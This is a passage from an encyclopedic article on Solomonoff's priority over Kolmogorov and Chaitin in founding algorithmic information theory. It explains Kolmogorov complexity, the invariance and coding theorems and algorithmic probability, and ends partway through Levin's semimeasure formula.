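# Solomonoff's priority over Kolmogorov in founding algorithmic information theory

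## Shortest programs and algorithmic probability

Algorithmic information theory is the study of how much information individual objects contain. Its measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object. This length is called Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published it in 1965. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff had already described it in a 1960 report and two 1964 papers. In *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, Gács and Vitányi (2011) ask whether it should be called "Solomonoff complexity" instead.

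The question of priority involves several ideas, and the same person need not have been first with all of them. Solomonoff defined complexity and proved its main property while developing a method of prediction. But according to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), his prediction formula uses all the programs that fit the data, not just the shortest.

### Descriptions and complexity

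Classical information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures the information in a message against a list of messages the sender might have chosen. If the list has $N$ equally likely entries, each message carries about $\log_2 N$ bits. This works badly for a single object that belongs to no obvious list. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, gives the example of *The Brothers Karamazov*. Dostoevsky wrote at most 16 novels, so if the list consists of his novels, the book contains at most 4 bits.

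Algorithmic information theory replaces the list with a machine. Let $T$ be a machine that takes strings of zeros and ones as programs and outputs other such strings. A description of a string $x$ is a program $p$ that makes $T$ output $x$, and the complexity of $x$ on $T$ is the length of the shortest description:

$$C_T(x) = \min\{|p| : T(p) = x\}$$

Here $|p|$ is the number of bits in $p$. Running time does not matter, so a program that takes a century to print $x$ is as good a description as one of the same length that takes a second.

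A string of a million zeros has a very short description, consisting of an instruction to print zeros and the number one million, which takes 20 bits in binary. The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but their complexity is also small, because one fixed program can compute any number of digits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives an upper bound of $\log n + 2\log\log n + 1$ bits for specifying the number of digits $n$, with logarithms to base 2, or about 30 bits for a million digits. Almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits prints a record of a million coin tosses, and one can do little better than a "print" command followed by the whole string.

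Most strings cannot be compressed much, because there are too few short programs. Only $2^k - 1$ strings are shorter than $k$ bits, so fewer than $2^k$ of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits can have programs that short, a fraction smaller than $2^{k-n}$. For instance, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Researchers call the incompressible strings random, though there is no sharp line between them and the rest.

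### The invariance theorem

As defined so far, complexity depends on both the string and the machine. Anyone can design a machine that prints *The Brothers Karamazov* when it reads the single bit 0, and on that machine the novel has complexity 1. No machine can do this for many strings, because there are too few short programs, but the example shows that no machine is best for every string. The invariance theorem establishes a weaker but sufficient kind of optimality.

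A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable prefix to its input. If $U$ is universal, then for every machine $T$ there is a finite string $r$ such that $U(rp) = T(p)$ for every program $p$. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, calls this universality "by adjunction". He contrasts it with a weaker property, which requires only that $U$ have some program for each output of $T$ that is at most a constant longer. The theorem is that, for every string $x$,

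$$C_U(x) \le C_T(x) + |r|$$

where $r$ depends on $T$ but not on $x$. The proof takes three lines. Let $p$ be a shortest program for $x$ on $T$, so that $|p| = C_T(x)$. Then $U(rp) = T(p) = x$, which makes $rp$ a description of $x$ on $U$. Its length is $C_T(x) + |r|$, and the shortest description on $U$ cannot be longer than that.

Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the construction to a self-extracting archive. A sender who doubts that a friend has the right decompression program attaches the program to the compressed file, which adds the same length whatever the size of the file. The machine $U$ needs a way to detect where $r$ ends and $p$ begins. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, puts a marker after each bit of the description of $T$, 0 for "more to come" and 1 for "end". This doubles the length, so a machine with a 250-bit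 description needs a 500-bit prefix.

If $T$ is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities of any string differ by at most the length of the longer prefix. If that prefix has 500 bits and a string's shortest program has 10,000 bits, the choice of machine creates an uncertainty of 5 percent, and the percentage approaches zero as programs get longer. For a 20-bit string, the bound is uninformative because 500 bits is 25 times the string's length. Gács notes that every string has complexity 0 on some optimal machine, and Shen says that it is meaningless to ask which of 000100010001001 and 10010000000 is more complex. Limiting the size of the machines would also limit the constants, as Gács observes, but someone would then have to choose the limit.

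Shen calls the result the Kolmogorov–Solomonoff optimality theorem. Without it, an object's complexity could depend heavily on the choice of programming language, so who proved it first matters to the priority dispute at least as much as who first thought of shortest programs.

### Algorithmic probability

Complexity takes account of one program only. Algorithmic probability takes account of all of them. Imagine that a universal machine $U$ reads its program bit by bit from the tosses of a fair coin. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program $p$ is $2^{-|p|}$. The algorithmic probability of $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$, which is the sum of these chances over all programs that have this effect:

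$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum includes only programs without superfluous bits at the end, because otherwise it would count the same run of tosses more than once. Gács and Vitányi present this as the cleaner, modern form of Solomonoff's idea, based on a later definition by the mathematician Leonid Levin.

Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, illustrate the definition with a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces this string with probability $2^{-100}$, about $10^{-30}$, the same as any other string of that length. Yet someone who saw it would suspect that a simple process had produced it. The string's algorithmic probability reflects this suspicion. If $U$ has, say, a 30-bit program that prints 1s, then running $U$ on a program chosen by coin tosses produces the string with probability at least $2^{-30}$, or about one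 in a billion.

The formula for $M$ uses a monotone machine, which writes its output from left to right and never erases any of it. A companion quantity, $m(x)$, is the chance that a machine outputs exactly $x$ and then stops. It needs a prefix machine, on which no halting program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can detect on its own where its program ends. This restriction keeps the sum of the program weights finite. If all $2^n$ strings of each length $n$ were valid programs with weight $2^{-n}$, every length would contribute 1 and the total would be infinite. On a prefix machine, the total is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality.

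Both $m$ and $M$ are semimeasures, meaning their probabilities may add up to less than 1. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) explains that under $M$, the probabilities of $x$ followed by 0 and $x$ followed by 1 add up to less than the probability of $x$, because some programs print $x$ and then halt or loop forever.

Changing the machine changes these probabilities by at most a constant factor and complexity by at most a constant number of bits. The two statements are equivalent, but the factor looks less harmless because a prefix of 500 bits allows a factor of $2^{500}$, or more than $10^{150}$.

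How far can the shortest program and the sum over all programs disagree? Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, imagines Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff, her late husband, on a back porch "just beyond the Universe". Each has brought a string, and the strings are equally long. Kolmogorov's computer searches for ten seconds and finds one program of 100 bits for his. Solomonoff's computer searches for ten seconds and finds $2^{50}$ programs for his, each of 110 bits. Kolmogorov says that his string is the less random, since 100 is less than 110. Solomonoff answers that Kolmogorov's program has a probability of $2^{-100}$, while his own programs together have

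$$2^{50} \times 2^{-110} = 2^{-60}$$

which is larger by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

### The coding theorem

The disagreement on the porch has a limit. Write $K(x)$ for complexity on a universal prefix machine. It exceeds ordinary complexity by at most about $2\log C(x)$ bits, which is the price of programs that mark their own ends. The coding theorem is the equation

$$K(x) = -\log m(x) + O(1)$$

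where $O(1)$ stands for an error that never exceeds some constant. The constant depends on the choice of $U$ and never on $x$, a condition that *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) spells out in a recent statement of the theorem. Levin published the result in 1974, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, the third discoverer of complexity, later found it again. It is not Solomonoff's. Gács and Vitányi write that it remained for later researchers, Kolmogorov and Levin, to discover the link between the two quantities.

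Half of the theorem is immediate. The shortest program contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the sum, so $m(x)$ is at least that large. The harder half is to show that a string with a high probability must have a short program, even if all its known programs are long. The proof turns probabilities into codewords:

1. Run all programs in parallel and keep, for each string, a running total of the weight of the programs that have printed it so far.
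2. Whenever the total for $x$ passes a new power of two, reserve a codeword for $x$ whose length is roughly the negative logarithm of the total.
3. The weights of the codewords for $x$ at least double from one to the next, so their sum is at most a small multiple of $m(x)$. If every codeword is a bit or two longer than strictly necessary, the weights of all codewords for all strings add up to no more than 1, and Kraft's inequality guarantees room for them.
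4. Build a prefix machine $F$ that repeats this bookkeeping and, on reading a codeword, prints the string that owns it.

In Gács's version, every $x$ has a program on $F$ of at most $-\log m(x) + 4$ bits. $U$ can imitate $F$ after some prefix $r$, so $K(x) \le -\log m(x) + 4 + |r|$ by the invariance argument, which is used in much of the theory.

This result applies to Solomonoff's string on the porch if the computers are prefix machines. The string's probability is at least $2^{-60}$, so it has a program of at most 64 bits on $F$ and of at most $64 + |r|$ bits on $U$. If its shortest program on $U$ has 110 bits, then $r$ must have at least 46 bits, which is possible. But the example does not scale, because $2^{500}$ shortest programs of 1,100 bits would have a combined weight of $2^{-600}$, and the same $r$ would then need at least 496 bits. Gács also shows that the number of shortest descriptions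 of any object is at most a universal constant. Many long programs for a string therefore imply a short one, and the example can hold only if $r$ is long enough.

The claim can also hold, in a looser sense, when the short program exists but nobody has found it. The two men had searched for just ten seconds. Grace Solomonoff suggests only that several programs may outweigh a single one "in our finite world in short periods of time", which the coding theorem allows.

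On monotone machines the link is slightly weaker. Let $Km(x)$ be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. Gács and Vitányi give the relation, which holds up to an additive constant, as

$$Km(x) - 2\log Km(x) \le -\log M(x) \le Km(x)$$

For a shortest program of 10,000 bits, the logarithmic term is about 27 bits. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Levin had conjectured that a constant would also be enough here, but Gács proved that it is not.

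Although the gap between the two quantities is small, they behave differently. If we use $2^{-Km(x)}$ as the probability of $x$, and the shortest program for $x$ goes on to print a 0, then $x$ followed by 0 has the same shortest program as $x$ and therefore the same probability. But $x$ followed by 1 also has positive probability, so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to more than the probability of $x$. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* shows that for computable sequences this happens at almost every step, although the excess shrinks toward zero in the long run. The sum over all programs never has this defect. The difference hardly matters for measuring information, but it is a reason to prefer the sum for predicting the next symbol, which was Solomonoff's aim.

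### Why nobody can compute them

No algorithm computes complexity. The proof adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twelve words", a phrase that seems to define the number in eleven. Suppose some program did compute complexity. One could build it into a second program that examines strings one after another and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would need 20 bits for the number one million and a fixed amount, perhaps a few thousand bits, for everything else. It would therefore describe, in a few thousand bits, a string that has no description shorter than a million. If the fixed part were longer, a larger number would produce the same contradiction.

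The argument rules out useful lower bounds as well as exact values. Shen applies it to a string produced by a million coin tosses. The string's complexity will almost certainly exceed 100,000 bits, but for most natural choices of machine, neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove that it does.

One can approximate the complexity of $x$ from above by running all short programs for longer and longer and noting the shortest that has printed $x$ so far. One can approximate its algorithmic probability from below by adding the weight of each new program that prints $x$. Both procedures converge to the right value, but there is no way to know when to stop, because a program that has printed nothing yet may still print $x$. This follows from the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. Grace Solomonoff compares algorithmic probability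 to pi, which people also know only through successive approximations, but with pi they can tell how large the remaining error is.

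## Solomonoff's 1960 report and 1964 papers

Solomonoff wanted a general rule for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. He thought almost every problem of induction, the step from past observations to new ones, could be put in this form by writing everything known as one long string and asking what comes next. The rule had to give each continuation a probability without requiring anyone to choose a theory of the data first. Complexity was a means to this end, and Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, calls it "a side product" of Solomonoff's approach to induction.

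### The route to the idea

By about the age of 16, Ray Solomonoff was looking for a general technique to solve all problems, Grace Solomonoff writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026). At the University of Chicago, where he enrolled in 1946, he studied under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to base probability on logic alone. Carnap assigned a probability to every possible description of the world before any observation, then used Bayes's rule to turn these starting probabilities into predictions. Under one of his rules, given in Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), if a sequence of $t$ binary symbols contains $k$ ones, the next symbol is a one with probability $(k+1)/(t+2)$. The rule ignores the order of the symbols, so after a hundred symbols of 010101..., it gives a probability of 51/102, or one half, even though the pattern continues with a 0.

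Solomonoff liked Carnap's direct step from data to prediction and his idea of representing the universe as a string of digits. But he objected that Carnap's starting probabilities depended heavily on the language of the description. Claude Shannon's information theory suggested another way to get these probabilities. Probable messages need few bits, so a method for storing data in the fewest possible bits would also yield probabilities. However, one can store any string in a single bit by defining that bit to stand for the string, and Solomonoff did not yet know how to rule out such definitions.

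In the summer of 1956, Solomonoff attended the Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. Gács and Vitányi recount an exchange there between him and John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem could be stated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered sequence prediction as a counterexample. McCarthy replied that if a machine had produced the known part of the sequence, whatever it produced next would be a reasonable prediction. The discussion stopped there. Many machines can produce the same beginning and then diverge, and nobody had a way to weigh them against one another.

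Solomonoff's manuscript *An Inductive Inference Machine*, dated 14 August 1956, which he passed around at the workshop, described a machine that sorts events into categories, derives new categories from the useful ones and tests them by their predictions. Grace Solomonoff finds only "glimmers" of the later theory in his writings of that year. In September the linguist Noam Chomsky presented his formal grammars, sets of rules that generate the sentences of a language, at a symposium at MIT. Solomonoff made them probabilistic, so that a string had some probability of belonging to a language rather than being simply inside or outside it. Solomonoff writes in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that a 1959 paper of his already used the prior likelihood of a language as a measure of its complexity, and Bayes's rule to find the language that best fitted a set of strings. He had therefore tied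 simplicity to prior probability before the 1960 report, though only for grammars.

Calvin Mooers, who ran an information-retrieval firm called the Zator Company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, liked Solomonoff's 1956 paper and offered to support "a program of purely speculative thinking". Solomonoff joined full time in about 1958. The firm consisted of Mooers, his wife, Solomonoff and a secretary, with visitors such as the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Its money came mainly from the military, and an Air Force research contract paid for the work on induction.

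### The Zator reports

*A Preliminary Report on a General Theory of Inductive Inference* appeared on 4 February 1960 as Zator report V-131. A revision, ZTB-138, followed in November. Its introduction calls a sequence simple, and gives it a high prior probability, if it has a very brief description. If the shortest description in zeros and ones has $N$ digits, the sequence gets the probability

$$P(x) = 2^{-N}$$

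A sequence whose shortest description has 100 digits is thus 1,024 times as probable as one that needs 110.

The next paragraph makes clear that a description is a program for a general-purpose computer that outputs the sequence. The exponent $N$ is therefore what people now call Kolmogorov complexity. Using a general-purpose computer also prevents the trick of storing everything in one bit, because it needs a prefix containing the novel to imitate a machine that has a novel built in.

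Gács and Vitányi say the rule combines simplicity, prior probability and the universal computer. They add that it revives Laplace's principle of indifference, the much-criticised advice to treat alternatives as equally probable when nothing distinguishes them. Solomonoff applied the principle to descriptions instead of outcomes, giving all descriptions of the same length the same probability. Outcomes differ in probability because some have shorter descriptions than others.

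Solomonoff qualified his rule almost immediately in the report, remarking that if a sequence has several descriptions, "each of these methods should be given some weight". In the abstract, he therefore treated the shortest input to the machine as an approximation to the prior probability and promised "a more exact formulation". This is good evidence that he never regarded complexity as the main result. Later in the report, he worked out some examples and discussed curve fitting and other continuous problems.

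Grace Solomonoff presents the more exact formulation as the modern sum over all programs, which makes the report look tidier than it is. Gács and Vitányi describe most of the text as "groping" and find Solomonoff still searching for the right expression.

### Four difficulties with the rule

Solomonoff faced four difficulties in his search, and Gács and Vitányi think he handled dependence on the machine best. $P(x)$ depends on the choice of computer because different computers have different shortest programs, but Solomonoff argued that the choice makes little difference as long as the sequence contains enough information. One would expect this condition from the invariance theorem.

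Solomonoff had more trouble with the total weight, which is infinite because the strings of each length contribute 1 to it. In the report, he multiplies the weight of a string of length $k$ by $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The contributions then shrink as length increases, and the total is $1/\varepsilon$, or 1,000 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Any finite total is enough for prediction, because predictions depend only on the ratios between weights.

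Gács and Vitányi call this device ad hoc. It penalizes long programs a second time, beyond the penalty for length that the theory intends, and the size of this extra penalty depends on $\varepsilon$, which nobody has a reason to set at any particular value. If $\varepsilon$ is set so that a program of 100 bits keeps about 90 percent of its original weight, a program of 10,000 bits keeps less than 0.01 percent. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller weakens the penalty but sends the total back toward infinity. The problem arose because Solomonoff's first machines needed markers to show where the input ended.

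The rule also allows too few probabilities. Prediction requires the probability of a continuation given what has come before, which is the ratio of two prior probabilities. If both are powers of two, so is the ratio. But a biased coin may land heads 70 percent of the time, and the nearest powers of two are 1/2 and 1. Solomonoff addressed this by adding up the probabilities of all continuations of a given length and then letting that length go to infinity. A sum of many powers of two can come as close to 0.7 as one likes. For example, 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 is 0.6875.

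Finally, the rule leaves out longer descriptions, as Solomonoff himself had noticed. Eight programs of 102 bits have a combined weight of $2^{-99}$, twice that of a single program of 100 bits, yet the rule ignores them whenever a shorter program exists. He extended the sum to all descriptions, with the same damping factor to keep it finite. The modern formula removes the last three difficulties. Its weights are coin-toss probabilities, so they cannot add up to more than 1, it counts every program, and ratios of its sums are not confined to powers of two. Solomonoff reached a version of this formula in 1964 but kept the older constructions alongside it.

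### The 1964 papers

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* came out in two parts in *Information and Control*, in March and June 1964. Its subject is how to continue a very long sequence that contains all the information one wants to use. As Sterkenburg points out, the problem and even the notation come from Carnap. Solomonoff wrote $c(a, T)$ for the degree to which the evidence $T$ confirms that $a$ comes next. He meant his methods to "bypass the explicit formulation of scientific laws".

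Part I offers four models of induction. One uses the universal machine and gives high prior probability to strings with "short and/or numerous" descriptions. To do this, Solomonoff introduced a forerunner of the monotone machine. Gács and Vitányi credit the paper with a universal prior based on his variant of such a machine.

Another model averages over all computable methods of assigning probabilities, without using descriptions of the data. Solomonoff observed that this average is not computable, and so is not one of the methods being averaged. A diagonal argument of the kind Sterkenburg discusses shows why. Given any computable prediction method, one can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the method gives the lower probability, or a 0 in case of a tie. The method then never gives the next symbol a probability above one half. The sequence is computable, so the average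 includes a method that predicts it with certainty. If that method has a weight of, say, one in a thousand, the average gives every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least one in a thousand. The average can therefore assign one half or less to the correct symbol at most nine times, because ten halvings would take it below that level. The original method does so every time, so the average must differ from it. The same argument applies to every computable method, so the average cannot be computable.

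Gács and Vitányi find Solomonoff's version of this model "tentative and overly complex", though Leonid Levin's later work vindicated the idea behind it. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff reported "strong heuristic arguments" that the last three of his four models were equivalent, and thought it likely, but not certain, that the first was too. In a 1967 report he found all four "effectively equivalent", though still "at varying levels of rigor".

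Part II applies the models to three problems, and Solomonoff acknowledged that the results got weaker from one to the next. His most rigorous treatment was of a sequence of independent trials with a fixed but unknown probability of success. For this he obtained Laplace's rule of succession, the same $(k+1)/(t+2)$ that Carnap had reached from symmetries of language, so the new theory agreed with Carnap's where order is irrelevant. A certain kind of Markov chain, in which each symbol depends on those just before it, required less certain approximations. For the grammars that had led him to this work, he could give only an "admittedly inadequate model", which he published in the hope that it would suggest improvements.

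### How much he had proved

Gács and Vitányi seem to disagree with Solomonoff about how firmly he established machine independence. They state that he proved the invariance theorem in the 1964 paper, and they already list it among the findings of the 1960 report. But in the report's abstract, Solomonoff wrote only that he had made independence "somewhat plausible". In the abstract of Part I of the 1964 paper, he cautioned that "few rigorous results are presented" and listed the degree of independence from the machine among the subjects of "informal investigations".

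Much of the conflict disappears because Gács and Vitányi and the 1960 abstract are discussing the machine independence of different quantities. Gács and Vitányi mean the length of the shortest program, for which the prefix argument is a complete proof. The 1960 abstract is about "extrapolation probabilities", which are the predictions themselves, and for these the same argument proves almost nothing. Suppose that changing the machine can change any prior probability by a factor of up to $c$. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, so it can change by a factor of up to $c^2$. With a prefix of 500 bits, $c^2$ is $2^{1000}$, which is too loose a bound to help predict whether the next symbol is a 0 or a 1. Showing that predictions agree in the long run requires a different kind of theorem, which Solomonoff published only in 1978. His caution in 1960 and 1964 was justified for predictions,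 which he cared about, but it does not weaken the simpler result about program length.

The dates are fairly secure. Grace Solomonoff cites both the February and November 1960 versions of the report for the $2^{-N}$ rule and for the remark about several descriptions, so Ray Solomonoff had the definition of complexity and an early form of algorithmic probability by February. She cites only the November version for machine independence, so November is the safer date for that idea. By 1964 he had published the invariance argument in a journal, along with a universal prior close to the modern one. Sterkenburg judges that the presentation lacked rigour and left others to make the ideas precise.

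### Early readers

The work circulated openly. The Air Force report went to every contractor who was, in the words of Gács and Vitányi, "even vaguely interested" in the subject. Minsky mentioned the findings prominently, the invariance theorem in particular, in a report to a symposium on applied mathematics in April 1961, which the American Mathematical Society printed the following year. His citation shows, independently of Solomonoff's own papers, that the result was in circulation four years before Kolmogorov published. It is weaker evidence that the work had found an audience, since Minsky had been a close friend of Solomonoff's since 1952 and a visitor at Zator.

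Others took little notice of Solomonoff's work. He lectured at local universities, where, according to Grace Solomonoff, students fell asleep or slipped out by the side door. Even Carnap, whose courses had helped to inspire the theory, may never have seen it. Sterkenburg found four pages of notes headed "R.J. Solomonoff" in Carnap's archive, but they date from March 1951, and he found no sign that Carnap read the later work. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin write in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (2023) that Solomonoff's work "remained almost unnoticed" until Kolmogorov's publications. They attribute the change partly to Kolmogorov's fame and partly to his clear definitions and proofs. Solomonoff's measure of information was part of a theory of prediction, and Gács and Vitányi concede that the formal definition of complexity is easy to miss there.

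## Kolmogorov, Chaitin and the name of the theory

Kolmogorov came to complexity from the foundations of probability. In 1933 he published the axioms that mathematicians still use, but they only govern how to calculate with probabilities. They do not explain what it means for a real coin to land heads with probability one half, or which records of tosses count as random. For a fair coin, a million heads in a row is as probable as any other record of a million tosses. Kolmogorov wanted a definition of randomness for a single record and a measure of information for a single object.

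### The 1963 paper on random numbers

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed calling an infinite sequence of zeros and ones random if the proportion of ones approaches a limit, and approaches the same limit in every subsequence that a permitted rule picks out. The second condition reflects the experience that no gambler wins in the long run by choosing when to bet. But von Mises never defined the permitted rules. If they included every mathematical function, one of them would pick out exactly the ones, so no sequence with a limit between 0 and 1 would be random. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed permitting only rules that an algorithm can carry out.

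Kolmogorov took up this programme in "On Tables of Random Numbers" (1963). Li and Vitanyi, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1989), quote his complaint that a frequency reached after infinitely many trials does not justify using probability in practice, where the number of trials is always finite.

In *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory* (1968), Kolmogorov dates his "first article on the subject" of complexity to early 1965, although some accounts treat his 1963 paper as the first. He describes the 1963 paper as an addition to von Mises's theory that developed the idea of permitted selection rules. Vovk and Shafer (2003), in *Kolmogorov's Contributions to the Foundations of Probability*, likewise separate his frequentist theory of 1963 from the algorithmic theory of randomness that he began in 1965. The best argument for the earlier date is that his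 1965 paper refers readers to the 1963 one for an "incomplete discussion" of how to define the random members of a set. This makes the 1963 paper a forerunner, but it does not define complexity.

Kolmogorov later found that selection rules were not enough to define randomness. Some sequences that are random by Church's definition have initial segments whose complexity grows only as fast as the logarithm of their length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a program of a few hundred bits might produce the first million symbols of such a sequence.

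### The 1965 paper

Kolmogorov's main paper on complexity, *Three approaches to the definition of the concept "quantity of information"* (1965), appeared in the first issue of the Russian journal *Problems of Information Transmission*, which received it on 9 January 1965. In the English translation, *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), he begins with two older approaches, counting the possible messages and using their probabilities. He then asks how either could measure the information in *War and Peace*, since nobody knows the set of "possible novels" or their probabilities.

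His third approach uses algorithms. Kolmogorov thought the most fruitful question was how much information one object contains about another, so he defined complexity in a conditional form. If $A$ is a method of programming that turns a program $p$ and an object $x$ into another object, the complexity of $y$ given $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$:

$$K_A(y \mid x) = \min\{|p| : A(p,x) = y\}$$

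The ordinary complexity $K_A(y)$ is the case where $x$ is some fixed, uninformative object. The information in $x$ about $y$ is the number of bits that $x$ saves:

$$I_A(x:y) = K_A(y) - K_A(y \mid x)$$

Kolmogorov's example starts with a table of random decimal digits. A second table lists the last digit of each one's square. A random digit carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. A 0 or a 5 in the second table reveals the original digit, but every other digit has two possible sources. A 4, for example, could have come from a 2 or an 8. One bit is therefore missing in eight cases out of ten, so the second table contains on average about 2.52 bits per digit about the first. For strings as short as 0110 and 1100, he considered it meaningless to ask how much information one contains about the other.

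Kolmogorov proved the paper's "fundamental theorem", the invariance theorem for conditional complexity, in a few lines by the prefix argument. He admitted that the choice of method still affects the result. But he supposed, without offering a proof, that reasonable methods would differ by hundreds of bits and not by tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* practically a definite number.

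In the conclusion, Kolmogorov sketched the application to randomness. If a set with $N$ members has a description much shorter than $\log_2 N$ bits, almost all of its members have a complexity close to $\log_2 N$, and he proposed calling these members random. For example, the set of all records of a million tosses with exactly 700,000 heads has a short description, and the base-2 logarithm of its size is about 881,000. A record from this set is random if no program much shorter than 881,000 bits produces it. The definition applies to finite records and needs no limiting frequencies, which resolves his complaint of 1963.

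The paper contains no universal prior and no method of prediction. In Shannon's theory, $x$ contains on average as much information about $y$ as $y$ does about $x$, but in the paper Kolmogorov could not derive this symmetry from his new definitions. He later wrote that the lack of such formulas had hindered the theory's development. In 1967 he and his student Leonid Levin showed that the symmetry holds up to an error of the order of the logarithm of the complexities involved.

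### What Kolmogorov conceded

The 1965 paper cites two works, a book of lectures on computable functions by Vladimir Uspensky and Kolmogorov's own 1963 paper, and does not mention Solomonoff. Semenov and colleagues write that Kolmogorov referred to Solomonoff's work in his publications, of which "the first was in 1965", but he did so only in later ones. Li and Vitanyi (1988), in *Two Decades of Applied Kolmogorov Complexity*, correctly date the printed citations from 1968 onward. Kolmogorov must have known of Solomonoff's work by 13 December 1967, when the journal received the manuscript of *Logical Basis*, which grew out of a lecture he had given in San Remo that September.

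Kolmogorov says in the paper that, as far as he knows, Solomonoff's article was the first published on the idea of revising information theory to cover individual objects. Historians usually quote only the next sentence, where he says he "came to similar conclusions" in 1963–1964, before becoming aware of Solomonoff's work. Later in the paper, he writes of the invariance theorem: "Credit for noting this relatively simple condition evidently belongs to Solomonov and me."

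Kolmogorov therefore conceded that Solomonoff had published first, but claimed to have made the discovery independently and took an equal share of the credit for the theorem. He did not say that Solomonoff had thought of it first. Of Solomonoff's work, he cited only Part I of the 1964 paper, which came out in March of that year, in the middle of the period when he said he had reached his own conclusions. Solomonoff's 1960 report shows that the two discoveries were not simultaneous, though anyone who knew only Kolmogorov's article could fairly think they were.

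In another statement, Kolmogorov calls the near-invariance of complexity a "basic discovery" that he made "independently from and simultaneously with" Solomonoff. He thus credits Solomonoff as a co-discoverer without conceding that Solomonoff came first. Gács and Vitányi quote this statement without giving a source, and it is in neither of Kolmogorov's two main papers. The abstract of a talk Kolmogorov gave in Moscow in November 1971, which Semenov and colleagues translate, similarly attributes the observation to "Solomonoff, Kolmogorov", in that order. It dates the observation to 1964–1965, the years in which the two men's journal articles appeared.

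Sources disagree about whether Kolmogorov had the idea earlier than he said. Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, reports that the journal *Uspekhi Matematicheskikh Nauk* announced talks by Kolmogorov "on this subject" in 1961 and the years after. Li and Vitányi say only that the talks were on "related subjects", while Gács and Vitányi say he was lecturing on description complexity itself by about April 1961. Li and Vitányi's version seems the most likely. Kolmogorov had good reason to mention any early lectures on description complexity when he explained in print how his work related to Solomonoff's, but he gave the dates 1963–1964. He had also worked on randomness for years, and a talk about that would fit the announcement. Even if Gács and Vitányi are right, Solomonoff's first report had appeared in February 1960, more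 than a year before.

Kolmogorov may not have cared much about priority. V'yugin (2019), in *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)*, recalls that after someone else solved a problem Levin was working on, Kolmogorov told Levin that they were mature enough "not to be disappointed when somebody else was the first".

### Chaitin's two papers

Gregory Chaitin was an 18-year-old undergraduate at the City College of New York when he submitted two papers on program length, in October and November 1965 according to Li and Vitanyi. In the first, published in 1966, he measured complexity by the size of the Turing machine needed to produce a string, counted in states and symbols. Li and Vitanyi find no invariant notion of complexity in this paper. When Kolmogorov cited it in 1968, he credited Chaitin with independently developing a concept of random sequences that the Swedish mathematician Per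 Martin-Löf had also used. Chaitin gave the standard definition of complexity and proved the invariance theorem at the end of his second paper, published in 1969.

It is hard to tell how early Chaitin had the definition. Wikipedia's *Kolmogorov complexity* gives October 1966 as the submission date of the second paper, almost a year later than Li and Vitanyi do, and adds that Chaitin revised it in December 1968 and cited both Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. He could have included the definition from the start or added it in the revision, when Kolmogorov's paper had been in print for more than three years. Li and Vitanyi quote Chaitin as saying that he and Kolmogorov proposed the definition independently in about 1965, when neither knew of the "related proposals made in 1960 by Ray Solomonoff".

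Chaitin plausibly worked independently, since an undergraduate in New York was unlikely to be reading the first issue of a Russian journal. But he was third even by the earliest of these dates, because Kolmogorov's paper had reached its journal nine months before Chaitin submitted anything. Chaitin gave Solomonoff more credit than Kolmogorov had, dating Solomonoff's work to 1960, but Li and Vitanyi complain that a later monograph by Chaitin cites only his own work on the subject.

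### Levin's semimeasure

Both complexity and algorithmic probability still needed work after 1965. The symmetry of information, among other relationships, held only up to a logarithmic error. Levin writes that such errors are negligible compared with an object's complexity but can exceed the information that two objects share, and that they "hindered the development of a transparent theory".

Algorithmic probability was still in the rough form Solomonoff had given it. The average in one of his 1964 models was not computable, so it fell outside the class of methods it averaged. In a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin, Levin solved this by instead considering all semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below. One can approximate algorithmic probability this way by adding the weights of more and more programs.

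An algorithm can list all the members of this class. It takes every possible program in turn, lets the program raise its estimates of the probabilities step by step, and ignores any step that would push the total above 1. Computable probability distributions have no such list, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish assigning its probabilities. An algorithm can also approximate a weighted average of the whole list from below, by approximating its members. The average is therefore itself a member of the class. For the probabilities of single objects, Levin writes it as

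$$m(x) = \sum_{i} \frac{r_i(x)}{2i^2}$$

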